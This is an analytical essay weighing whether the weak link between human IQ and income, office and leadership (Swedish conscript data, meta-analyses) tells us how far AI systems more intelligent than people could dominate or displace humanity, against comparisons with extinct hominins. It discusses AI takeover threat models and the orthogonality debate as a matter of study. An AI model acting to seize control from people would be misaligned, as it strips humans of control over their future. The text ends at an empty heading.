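# What differences in human intelligence tell us about power gaps between humans and AI

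## The question, the two comparisons and the terms

People who score higher on intelligence tests earn somewhat more on average, but they do not rule over others as a group. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what this implies for machines more intelligent than any person. Some think greater intelligence would help a machine roughly as it helps a clever person, and that money, allies and legal standing would still matter a great deal. Others think people differ too little in intelligence for their careers to be a good guide, and that a better one is the fate of the Neanderthals and other close relatives of modern humans, all of whom are now extinct.

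Many researchers believe that advanced AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Their argument assumes that AI systems more intelligent than people could take control from them. Grace (2022) challenged that assumption in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She noted that someone with an IQ of 130, well above the average of 100, can expect to earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than an average scorer. She also pointed out that elected politicians are only slightly smarter than average, that Mensa, the society for people with very high test scores, is not a major force in the world, and that elephants are far cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. Grace still called existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she knew of no good reason to expect intelligence to outweigh every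 other advantage.

Defenders of the risk case usually answer that people are too alike in intelligence for any of this to matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this reply in a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He imagined AI taking many years to reach the level of a "village idiot" and then passing the physicist Ed Witten moments later. In an excerpt that the research centre CSER posted as *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, he said that most people picture the idiot and the genius at opposite ends of a scale, which he thinks is the wrong picture for AI. Grace had expected this reply. She wrote that in many tasks, including chess, the gap between mediocre and top human performance is large compared with the range below mediocre.

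Defenders set aside comparisons between people and turn instead to apes and other hominins (members of the human lineage after its split from the chimpanzee lineage). AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* collects several examples. Bostrom asked why neither chimpanzees nor Neanderthals had switched humanity off, and answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "the gorilla problem" to mean the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. A reader commenting on *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that if AI comes to compete with humans ecologically, humans will probably go extinct, as *Paranthropus* and *Homo habilis* did.

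### The arguments in premises

The argument from people runs as follows.

1. Among people, higher measured intelligence goes with only a little more power.
2. The gap between AI systems and people will resemble the gaps among people.
3. So greater intelligence in AI systems need not bring dominance over humanity.

Psychologists' and economists' studies of income, occupation and office bear on premise 1, as does the statistical question of how large an effect can be when the correlation is weak. Premise 2 depends on how wide the human range of intelligence is, how much room there is above it, and how much an AI system differs from a clever person in other ways, such as being able to run as thousands of copies and having no vote. The influence that AI systems have gained as they have improved is more direct evidence, but only about systems that already exist.

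The argument from hominins needs one more step than its defenders usually state.

1. Where hominin populations with a larger gap in ability met, the abler population replaced the other.
2. The gap in ability brought about the replacement.
3. The gap between AI systems and people will resemble those gaps.
4. So AI systems abler than people would probably dominate or replace them.

Tools, bones and ancient DNA are relevant to premise 1, which claims both that replacement happened and that the populations differed in ability. Premise 2 requires ruling out other explanations. Modern humans may have prevailed because there were more of them, and a small population can die out by chance. The evidence for premise 3 is again about what AI systems are like. Grace's view that humans owe their power mainly to knowledge they share and accumulate is a problem for both arguments, since both start from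 what individual minds can do.

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. It can be true both that AI systems probably would dominate and that they need not, just as a heavy favourite can lose. Grace was objecting to a claim of near-certainty, and the argument from people suits that purpose well. The argument from people would contradict the argument from hominins outright only if it concluded that AI systems probably would *not* dominate.

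The two arguments conflict in their premises about resemblance. An AI system's advantage cannot resemble both the gap between two office workers and the gap between two species in the respects that matter for power, and it could resemble neither. The advantage also has no fixed size. Grace was writing about systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, but developers may go on to build systems far beyond that. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that her objections either have answers in earlier work or don't apply to a slightly different version of the risk argument. If the risk argument were about whatever systems developers eventually build, rather than the first to slightly exceed human level, premise 2 of the argument from people would be much harder to defend.

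The two sides are choosing between what forecasters call reference classes, which are sets of past cases used to estimate what will happen in a new one. Someone guessing how long a kitchen renovation will take can look at all renovations or only at those in old houses, and will get different answers. People in modern societies form a very large class with good measurements, while encounters between hominins form a tiny class that nobody measured at the time. This is a reason to trust findings about people more, but it gives no reason to think an AI system belongs in that class. Elephants and gnats form a third class, in which elephants are more intelligent but neither rule gnats nor have displaced them.

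The size of a gap may also be the wrong way to sort cases. In the comments of The Argument, an online magazine, one reader repeated the standard reply that intelligence seems unimportant only because the gaps between humans are small. Another made the better point that gaps of the same size can make a big difference in some cases and none in others, so the debate needs a specific argument about AI and humans.

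### IQ, correlation and slope

An IQ score shows where a person ranks relative to other people. Test-makers compare the person's answers with those of a large sample and set the scale so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the average, is 15 points. Scores follow a bell curve fairly closely, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about one in 44 scores above 130. A score of 130 means only that a person is two standard deviations above the average, not that they have 30 percent more of something than a person at 100. The scale would have no position for a machine that beat every human on every question, so saying that an AI has "an IQ of 1,000" has no definite meaning.

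The argument from people uses both correlation and slope. Correlation measures how closely two quantities vary together, on a scale from -1 to 1. Slope is how much one quantity changes, on average, for each one-unit increase in the other.

Imagine a town where the average income is $50,000, the standard deviation of income is $30,000, and the correlation between IQ and income is 0.3. The slope is the correlation times the spread of income divided by the spread of IQ:

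$$0.3 \times \frac{\$30{,}000}{15} = \$600 \text{ per IQ point}$$

Residents with an IQ of 130 therefore earn $68,000 on average, which is $18,000 more than residents with an IQ of 100. But their incomes have a standard deviation of about $28,600, so they vary almost as widely as incomes in the whole town. If their incomes followed a bell curve, which real incomes don't quite do, roughly one in four of them would earn less than the town's average. High scorers do noticeably better as a group, even though a score is a poor guide to any one person's income. Grace's range of $6,000 to $18,500 for 30 points is about $200 to $620 a point.

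Now suppose that the residents were much more alike, with a standard deviation of 5 IQ points instead of 15, and that each point still brought $600. The correlation would fall to about 0.1, even though intelligence would be just as useful. The reply that people are too alike is therefore sound against a weak correlation, which can come from a narrow range as well as from a small effect. It works less well against a slope, which is already a rate per point. Defenders then have to say that each point starts to bring more somewhere beyond the scores that people actually get, and human data alone cannot show that.

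### What "intelligence" means

Measured intelligence, meaning whatever intelligence tests score, is the narrowest of the notions used here. The studies of income and holding office use it because test scores are the data researchers can collect.

Most writers on AI risk use "intelligence" in a broader sense. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew on more than 70 earlier definitions to define it as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also use the word broadly in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that nerds do not run the world, but by "intelligence" they mean what separates humans from mice, not what separates nerds from jocks. They include charisma because it comes from the brain as much as engineering talent does. *Intelligence as Privilege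 Escalation* similarly grants that the most politically powerful people are not the smartest, but adds that part of their charisma is cognitive, so they may be smarter than they seem.

Defining intelligence more broadly, as the ability to achieve goals, makes evidence about test scores much less telling. If tests capture only a small part of that ability, a weak link between scores and power is consistent with a strong link between ability and power. But someone who uses this definition cannot then cite an AI system's results in mathematics or programming as proof that it has overtaken people in intelligence, because the system would also need charm, judgement and command of an organisation.

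It is easy to confuse the ability to achieve goals with success itself. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel described doing so in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026). Asked what intelligence is, he answered that it is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. His questioner asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Defining intelligence as skill with abstract concepts gave him the opposite result, because physicists do not run the world and the most powerful people plainly do not have the most of that skill.

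If intelligence is defined as success at getting what one wants, the claim that intelligence brings power is true by definition and therefore uninformative. Premise 1 of the argument from people is then false whatever the studies find. The claim that a more intelligent AI would overpower humanity is then true but also uninformative, because it leaves open whether any AI would be "intelligent" in that sense.

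Patel conceded a little too much, however, because ability differs from success. A chess player whose opponents start without a queen wins more games without being more skilled. Stalin succeeded in one environment, with a party and a state behind him, whereas the definition covers a *wide range* of environments. Patel makes nearly the same point about Trump, whose power he traces to a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. But nobody can measure the ability to achieve goals directly, because that would require watching the same person start from many different positions in life. People therefore tend to infer the ability from the success, so explaining the success by the ability is again circular.

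*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that the standard argument for existential risk from AI relies on such a shift of meaning. The argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, which Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon accept each premise on its own but think "intelligence" means something different in each. In their view, a system would need more of the general intelligence that people have to escape human control. That includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it matters, as an adult playing chess with a small child may decide to let the child win. The orthogonality thesis, they argue, holds only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to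 a given end. Programs that play Go better than any human have a lot of instrumental intelligence but are no threat, because they model only the game. Müller and Cannon argue that if such a program could consider bribing or killing its opponent, there would be no good reason why it couldn't also consider whether winning at Go is worth a life.

Within months, the mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes being able to consider a proposition from coming to accept it. Greater intelligence, for example, makes an agent less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, a superintelligent Go player could consider the proposition that killing everyone has negative utility, and would reject it if "utility"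 meant games won. It could also consider changing its goal, but it would judge the change by its current goal and so would nearly always keep that goal. Häggström admits that the risk argument fails in one case, where there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts that it is true.

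Häggström has the stronger argument on the charge as Müller and Cannon framed it, because being able to raise a question does not determine how one answers it. But he does not refute the point of their Go example: even superhuman skill threatens nobody if it is limited to one game, so the notion has to include breadth.

Their dispute is about what an AI system would want, while the comparisons with people and hominins are about what it could achieve. Those comparisons risk the same kind of slip in the meaning of "intelligence". The argument from people starts with test scores and ends with a conclusion about the ability to achieve goals. There are no test scores for hominins such as Neanderthals, so archaeologists infer their abilities from what they left behind. Anyone who also infers those abilities from the Neanderthals' extinction is again defining intelligence as success.

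### What "power" means

Grace complained that "control" and "power" are vague in this debate, and argued that control is not zero-sum, so one party can gain some without another losing any. Power in general is the ability to bring about the outcomes one wants, even when others oppose them. The word covers at least three different things here.

Someone can have a larger share of what a society offers, such as more income, a better job or more say. A surgeon who earns four times as much as her neighbour can buy a bigger house, but she cannot force him to leave his. Dominance in the strict sense is control over a particular rival. Grace means this when she imagines Charlotte, who is more intelligent, and David, who starts with more resources, and asks why anyone should expect Charlotte to end up with the greater share of control. One population can also displace another, taking its place through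 killing, competition, absorption or chance.

Control and displacement do not always occur together. AI Impacts observes that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. A population can also displace its neighbours without controlling them, for example by taking most of the game in a valley and raising more children.

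The two sides use evidence about different things. Grace's income figures, and most of the research behind the argument from people, measure shares within a society whose laws protect the less successful. Her point about elected politicians concerns something closer to control, but voters grant that control and can take it back. The hominin record shows displacement but contains almost no evidence of whether any hominins ruled others. Yet both arguments end in a claim about control. The version in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* concludes that AI will dominate humans.

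So each argument would still need a further step even if its data were perfect. Those who reason from differences among people have to explain why AI systems would stay bound by arrangements such as property law, elections and the need for other people's cooperation, which limit a clever person's advantage to a larger share. Those who reason from hominins have to explain why AI systems and humans would compete for the same things, as two populations of hunters in one valley do, and why the losers could not negotiate a settlement.

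## How well test scores predict income, office and leadership

In Sweden, which has some of the best records, members of parliament and heads of large companies score roughly one standard deviation (15 IQ points) above the average man on an intelligence test. Engineers score about the same and doctors a little higher. Measured intelligence therefore helps people reach high positions, but many people with the same scores never do. Research also links higher scores to higher salaries and to leadership at work, though the effects are mostly smaller.

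These findings broadly support the first premise of the argument from people, that people with higher measured intelligence tend to have only a little more power. But none of the studies measured whether one person can get their way against another who resists.

### Political office

For decades Sweden required nearly all young men to do military service and tested them before assigning them. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 with records of everyone who stood for municipal or national office between 1982 and 2010. The men took the test at 18 or 19, so university had not yet affected their scores, and they had a reason to try because good results led to better postings. The army reports results on a scale from 1 to 9, in steps of half a standard deviation. Everyone above an IQ of about 126 gets a 9, so the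 scale cannot show differences above that level.

Over six elections from 1991 to 2010, the average man scored 5.1. Unsuccessful candidates for municipal councils averaged 5.6, councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. Mayors were 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, equivalent to an IQ of about 110. Members of parliament were 0.84 above, equivalent to about 113. Grace's description of elected politicians as only slightly smarter than average is fair, though it slightly understates the scores of members of parliament.

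Elected politicians score higher on tests than the general population, and family background explains only a minor part of the difference. If privileged families produced both the high scores and the political careers, the scores themselves would matter little. Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their own siblings and found a gap in test scores 70 percent as large as the gap between politicians and the general population. The fathers of councillors also had incomes much like those of other men their age.

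Political parties seem to do some of the selecting. Swedish parties rank their candidates on a list, and those near the top are the most likely to win seats. Candidates in the top spot had higher average scores than those at any lower rank. Competition for these places is about the closest thing in the data to a contest between rivals, and higher scorers tend to win it. But they win only a place on a ballot, and the losers can still vote against them or join another party.

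Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that ability rises steadily with political power, but one of their comparisons does not quite fit. Swedish mayors score slightly lower than members of parliament. Yet they also report that Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, and that municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP.

Sweden is also a stable democracy where nobody takes office by force, so the data cannot show whether intelligence would help someone take power against others' will. Dal Bó and colleagues warn against extending their results to the rest of the world.

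### Why doctors outscore mayors

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman brought the Swedish figures into the debate about AI in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They used a table by Dal Bó and colleagues that compares politicians with men in other sought-after occupations in 2011. The version below adds the leadership score, which Barak and Edelman left out. Army psychologists gave this score, also from 1 to 9, after interviewing the conscripts who had scored at least 5 on the intelligence test and judging traits such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility.

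| Occupation | Test score | Standard deviations above the mean | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
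| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 5.8 | 513 |

The figures for politicians are slightly lower than those above because they cover a single year.

Barak and Edelman note that people who make long-range decisions for many others, such as mayors and chief executives, have lower test scores than doctors and economists but earn more. They think this fits a general pattern. More intelligence improves work that can be judged on its own merits, such as an engineer's bridge or a programmer's code. But a strategy for a company or a country plays out over years among many unpredictable people, so beyond some point extra intelligence stops improving it. They expect an AI system to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive, and see no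 reason to assume such systems would end up leading society.

The table is weak evidence for this, because an occupation's average score depends on who applies and how employers or schools choose among them. Doctors in Sweden must first get into university on their school grades, which correlate with test scores, but mayors face no such requirement. If Sweden chose mayors by examination, their average score would jump, even though intelligence would be no more useful in the job. Many able people also prefer medicine or research to management. This lowers the average score among leaders, but it doesn't show that those people would have led badly.

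Comparisons within one line of work are more informative. In politics, members of parliament score higher on the intelligence test than councillors, and in business, heads of large firms score higher than heads of small ones. So intelligence seems to help people who try to lead. Differences in leadership ability may explain why it doesn't help more. Academic economists score only slightly higher than heads of large firms on the intelligence test but much lower on leadership.

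### Chief executives

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the same army records to study chief executives. Its sample contained about 1.3 million men, of whom 26,000 ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. Of these, 148 ran a large company, defined as one with more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion) in assets.

The typical (median) head of a large company scored higher on the test than 83 percent of men, while the typical head of a small company scored higher than only 66 percent. The typical head of a large company also ranked above 92 percent of men on the psychologists' interview, was taller than 74 percent, and earned more than 99.9 percent.

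The difference between leaders and doctors that Barak and Edelman stress nearly disappears when the leaders are heads of these very large companies. Adams and colleagues report that these heads averaged about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean and physicians about 1.2, a gap of less than three IQ points. Barak and Edelman's figure of 0.85 comes from a group that includes every firm with at least 250 employees.

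Men with test scores in the top 4 percent were about five times as likely as other men to run a large company, but the odds were very low for both groups. About 51,000 men had such scores, and some 25 of them, or roughly one in 2,000, ran a large company. Among all other men the figure was about one in 10,000. The high scorers made up about 17 percent of the heads of large companies.

Only about one in twenty heads of large companies scored below the 46th percentile. Adams and colleagues conclude that good traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. "Necessary" is a little strong, because some heads did score below that level.

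In predicting who became a chief executive, the interview score received 58 percent of the weight, the intelligence test 31 percent and height 12 percent. By this measure, a centimetre of height counted as much as about 0.9 IQ points. The typical head of a large company ranked above 95 percent of men on the three traits combined.

That last figure is relevant to the broader definition of intelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, which includes charisma and other social skills. The typical head of a large company is at the 83rd percentile on the test alone and the 95th on the combination, or about 0.9 and 1.7 standard deviations above the mean on a bell curve. So ability is much more closely linked to success when "ability" covers more than test scores. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the broader definition, since Adams and colleagues chose the weights because they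 predicted who became a chief executive, and height is not an ability.

Even on the combined measure, more than 60,000 men ranked above the typical head of a large company. Some had gone into other work. Of those whose occupation was on record, about 7 percent were teachers or academics, 5 percent worked in medicine and 7 percent in engineering. But a third were managers in companies, the career that leads to a chief executive's job. These roughly 18,000 managers outnumbered the heads of large companies by more than 100 to one.

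Most of the 18,000 were bound to miss out whatever companies were looking for, because there were only 148 posts at the top. But half of the people who got those posts ranked below the 95.4th percentile on these three traits. If companies had chosen strictly by the traits, they would have filled the posts from the extreme top of the ranking. Adams and colleagues doubt that a distaste for the job could explain this, because so many of the able managers would have to share it. They suggest work experience, early connections and luck, none of which they measured.

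Founders who ran their own family firms scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations lower on these traits, on average, than chief executives of companies outside family control. Yet a founder who owns the company usually has more control over it than a hired executive, who answers to a board.

Adams and colleagues examined whether test scores also predict how chief executives run their companies once they have the job. They studied about 1,700 executives who had moved between companies, which let them separate the effect of the executive from that of the company. Executives with higher scores tended to borrow more and make more acquisitions, but their companies were, if anything, slightly less profitable. Adams and colleagues suspect that struggling companies seek out more able executives, which would produce this result even if the executives helped. The executives' traits explained only 2 or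 3 percent of the differences in how they ran their companies. These results give little support to the idea that test scores measure strategic skill, although profits are a noisy indicator of it.

### Leadership at work

Most leaders are neither politicians nor chief executives. In *Childhood General Cognitive Ability Predicts Leadership Role Occupancy*, Daly, Egan and O'Reilly (2015) studied 17,000 working people from two groups of Britons whom researchers had followed since childhood. People who scored one standard deviation higher on ability tests in childhood were 6.2 percentage points more likely to hold a leadership role as adults.

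The difference looks larger when one compares children who scored well above average with those who scored well below. In one group, Daly and colleagues found that 37.3 percent of those one standard deviation above average later held leadership roles, against 25.4 percent of those one standard deviation below. In the other group, the figures were 27.8 and 15.1 percent, so the higher scorers were nearly twice as likely to become leaders. They also found that people with higher childhood scores supervised more employees, and that education accounted for part of the link, perhaps because employers often want a degree for jobs that involve managing others. A supervisor's authority is narrow, however, because it comes from the employer, covers only working hours and ends when either person leaves the job.

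Test scores predict even less about how well people lead, at least as judged by those around them. In *Intelligence and leadership*, Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004) combined many earlier studies and concluded that the relationship between intelligence and leadership was considerably weaker than researchers had thought. The correlation between tested intelligence and ratings of a leader's effectiveness was 0.17. This means that a leader who scores one standard deviation above other leaders is rated, on average, only about a sixth of a standard deviation higher.

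*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) offers a possible reason for the low correlation. If ratings rise with intelligence up to a point and then fall, a straight line through the data will be nearly flat even though intelligence matters. Simonton had worked out in 1985 where the peak should be. He assumed that people accept a leader cleverer than themselves but stop understanding anyone more than about one standard deviation above them. He also assumed that group members cleverer than the leader will criticise and undermine him.

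Let $z$ be the leader's distance above the group's average, in standard deviations, and let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$. The leader's potential influence is then the share of the group who look up to him and can follow him, minus the share who can outargue him:

$$[\Phi(z) - \Phi(z-1)] - [1 - \Phi(z)]$$

This is largest at $z = \tfrac{1}{2} + \ln 2$, or about 1.2. In an office where the average IQ is 106, the ideal leader would have an IQ of about 124. In a cleverer group, the ideal would be higher.

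Antonakis and colleagues tested the prediction by asking subordinates, peers and bosses to rate middle managers, most of whom worked at multinational companies. The 171 managers who also took a 12-minute intelligence test had an average IQ of about 111. As predicted, ratings for good leadership rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The pattern held for eight of the ten desirable leadership styles in the questionnaire. Intelligence made no clear difference to ratings for undesirable styles, such as avoiding decisions.

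The evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for the decline. The managers' scores roughly followed a bell curve, so only about ten of the 171 would have had IQs above 128, where Antonakis and colleagues report a clear decline. They also assume that when clever leaders simplify, they usually seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. They accept that a leader who could put things plainly without annoying anyone would escape the limit, and that more intelligence would then always help, though by less and less. The assumption seems doubtful as a general rule, because teachers explain things plainly every day without annoying people.

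People's opinion of a leader can also differ from what the leader achieves. Antonakis and colleagues stress this, using American presidents as an example. Among 41 presidents, estimates of intelligence correlated at 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance, but the brightest presidents tended to enter office with the narrowest victories. Intelligence may therefore help people more in using power than in gaining it. The estimates are somewhat suspect, because anyone judging a dead president's intellect probably knows how his presidency turned out.

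Judging by one trait, people with high test scores are only slightly more likely to have a temperament that suits leadership. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Personality-Intelligence Relations Excluding Project Talent*, pooled 571 samples with more than 400,000 people and found a correlation of only -0.08 between general mental ability and neuroticism, the tendency to worry and become upset. Swedish conscripts' test scores correlated more strongly with their leadership scores, at 0.34, but the army's psychologists saw each man's test result before interviewing him, which may have influenced their judgement.

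### Income and wealth

*Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success* (Strenze, 2007) combined long-running studies that measured people's intelligence first and their success later. Intelligence had a correlation of more than 0.5 with education, about 0.4 with occupational status and only about 0.2 with income.

In the Swedish records, Adams and colleagues found that men in general earned about 10 percent more for each standard deviation of test score, after allowing for height and the interview score. Each standard deviation on the interview went with about 12 percent more. When they compared brothers and also allowed for education, the figure for test scores was about 7 percent, so most of the link between test scores and earnings did not come from growing up in a richer home.

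These percentages understate the value of intelligence. The 10 percent figure comes from a comparison that treats being a doctor, lawyer, engineer, finance professional or chief executive as a separate cause of high pay. It therefore leaves out, for example, the extra income a clever man earns because he got into medical school. Even so, income varies greatly for other reasons. Adding all three traits to the analysis raised the share of variation in earnings it explained from 4.5 to 7.9 percent.

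Traits also explain little of the pay at the very top. Heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as men outside these well-paid occupations. After Adams and colleagues adjusted for the three traits, these heads still earned 9.7 times as much.

A fortune can buy companies or fund campaigns, so wealth may be closer to power than a salary is. Zagorsky (2007), in *Do You Have to Be Smart to Be Rich?*, examined income and wealth in a large survey of American baby boomers. Each additional IQ point was associated with a few hundred dollars more income a year, similar to the range Grace gives. But after controlling for other differences between people, he found no clear relationship between IQ and wealth. This suggests that clever people do not reliably save more of what they earn. Most of the people surveyed were in their forties and owned houses and pensions rather than companies,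 so the result has little bearing on who acquires a fortune large enough to bring influence.

### Whether the advantage levels off at the top

The writer Malcolm Gladwell popularized the idea that IQ points above about 120 bring no further real-world advantage. If he were right, one could argue from human careers that an AI system would gain little from being smarter than the smartest people. Researchers have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about his claim.

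*The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (Keuschnigg et al., 2023) compares the wages and army test scores of about 59,000 Swedish men. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then leveled off at around one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) analysed four large studies that had followed Americans and Britons from youth. It found no score above which more ability stopped helping, and almost no outcome for which more ability was harmful. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has tracked exceptionally able American children since the 1970s, supports this finding. Even within the top 1 percent, the children with the highest scores later earned more doctorates and patents than those with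 the lowest.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Keuschnigg and colleagues asked how clever the highest earners are, while Brown and colleagues asked how well the cleverest people do. If each extra IQ point adds a little to a person's expected pay, but luck multiplies a few people's pay by ten, the highest earners will mostly be the lucky ones, with good but not outstanding scores. A higher score will still raise expected pay, even among the highest scorers.

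Adams and colleagues found both patterns in a single data set. The typical head of a large company was in the top 0.1 percent for earnings but only in the top 17 percent for intelligence, which resembles a plateau. To check whether very high intelligence might be a handicap for chief executives, they also split the highest scorers into four groups, each about 1 percent of the population. Pay kept rising with test scores in nearly a straight line. The finding of Keuschnigg and colleagues is therefore good evidence that enormous salaries do not require enormous intelligence, but not that pay stops rising with intelligence.

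American figures suggest that top executives are abler than the Swedish figures do. Adams and colleagues cite an estimate that 38.6 percent of the heads of America's 500 largest companies attended universities whose entry scores would probably put them in the top 1 percent of ability. These companies are larger than Swedish ones, so they may well choose abler people. But the estimate relies on which university a person attended instead of a test score, and a famous university also provides friends and a reputation. The Swedish figures are more reliable because every man took the same test.

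The evidence against a plateau also has limits. Doctorates and patents come from the kind of work in which Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to matter most, and neither gives the holder much authority over other people. For positions of command, the best evidence that gains continue is the pay of Swedish chief executives. Their pay rises largely with the size of the company they run, and running a bigger company is at least a form of control over more people and money.

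### The effects on one scale

The table shows how far above average each group scored on intelligence, in standard deviations and in IQ points. The original results for income and rated leadership are correlations, so those figures are for people one standard deviation above average in that outcome. The British figure comes from the share of leaders at each level of ability, assuming that the share rises in a straight line.

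| Group | Standard deviations above average | IQ points above average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders with high ratings for effectiveness, compared with other leaders | 0.17 | 3 | Judge and colleagues |
| People with high incomes | 0.2 | 3 | Strenze |
| Britons in leadership roles at work | 0.2–0.3 | 3–4 | Daly and colleagues |
| Unsuccessful candidates for Swedish councils | 0.3 | 4 | Dal Bó and colleagues |
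| Heads of small Swedish companies | 0.45 | 7 | Adams and colleagues |
| Swedish councillors | 0.5 | 7 | Dal Bó and colleagues |
| Swedish mayors | 0.68 | 10 | Dal Bó and colleagues |
| Swedish members of parliament | 0.84 | 13 | Dal Bó and colleagues |
| Swedish engineers | 1.0 | 15 | Adams and colleagues |
| Heads of large Swedish companies | 1.0 | 16 | Adams and colleagues |
| Swedish physicians | 1.2 | 18 | Adams and colleagues |

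## What a weak correlation can and cannot show

Swedish mayors, members of parliament and heads of large companies average 10 to 16 IQ points above other men. Some people argue from facts like these that a much larger gap in intelligence would also bring only a little more power. That inference can fail even if the facts are right, and a simple model helps to show where.

Let $I$ be a person's intelligence and $P$ their power, both in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that

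$$P = rI + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between intelligence and power, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, which covers everything else that affects power, such as family, charm, ambition and luck. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to intelligence. A reasonable value for $r$ is 0.3, which lies between Strenze's correlations for income and for occupational status. Each extra standard deviation of intelligence then adds 0.3 standard deviations of power on average, and intelligence accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in power.

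### Why rulers are seldom geniuses

About 8,000 people alive today are at or above the one-in-a-million level for power, which is 4.75 standard deviations above average. Because power and intelligence are both measured in standard deviations here, we can use the same 0.3 to predict intelligence from power. The expected intelligence of someone at the one-in-a-million level is 0.3 × 4.75, or about 1.4 standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of about 121.

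People at that level of power would still vary a lot in IQ. About two-thirds would have IQs between 107 and 136, one in twenty would be above 145, and one in fifteen would be below 100. So even if intelligence helps at every level, we should expect most rulers to seem bright rather than brilliant, and a few to seem rather dim. A reader of Patel's essay asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. In the model, about one in 6,000 people at this level of power would score below 70, compared with one in 44 of the whole population.

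Barak and Edelman reasoned that if the skill IQ tests measure were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. Suppose the 148 heads of large companies in the Swedish army records were the most powerful of the 1.3 million men in the sample. They would then average about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean for power. With a correlation of 0.3 between test scores and power, their average test score would be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the actual figure was about 1.0. An average of three standard deviations would require a correlation of about 0.76. Barak and Edelman's test can therefore rule out that intelligence matters more than everything else combined, but not that it matters a good deal.

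They anticipated the reply that companies might be failing to hire clever enough executives, but thought this implausible because the high pay of chief executives gives companies strong reason to choose well. But a company that chooses well still has to weigh intelligence against other qualities. If intelligence and a talent for leadership were unrelated, only two or three of the 1.3 million Swedish men would be three standard deviations above average in both, so most of the 148 posts would have to go to people who were less exceptional in at least one of them.

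Patel guessed that extreme power might be even less related to skill with abstract concepts than to height. The Swedish figures suggest the opposite, at least for business, because the typical head of a large company stood out more for his test score than for his height.

### The same effect in a wider range

Now imagine a population in which intelligence varies ten times as widely, while each unit of it still brings the same amount of power and everything else matters as much as before. The correlation becomes

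$$\frac{0.3 \times 10}{\sqrt{(0.3 \times 10)^2 + 0.91}} \approx 0.95$$

Intelligence now accounts for 91 percent of the variation in power instead of 9 percent, even though it is no more useful than before.

Psychologists use this arithmetic routinely, for example when a university has admitted only applicants with high test scores and they want to know how well the scores predict grades. RDocumentation's *rangeCorrection*, a manual page for statistical software, gives the usual formula for estimating what the correlation would have been among all applicants:

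$$R = \frac{r\,(S/s)}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2 (S/s)^2}}$$

Here $r$ and $s$ are the correlation and the standard deviation of scores in the narrow group, and $R$ and $S$ are the same quantities in the wide one. With $r = 0.3$ and $S/s = 10$, the formula again gives 0.95. Researchers can sometimes check the corrected figure for university applicants, because another university may have taken some of those the first one rejected, but nobody can check it for a population ten times as varied as humanity.

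### Who comes out ahead

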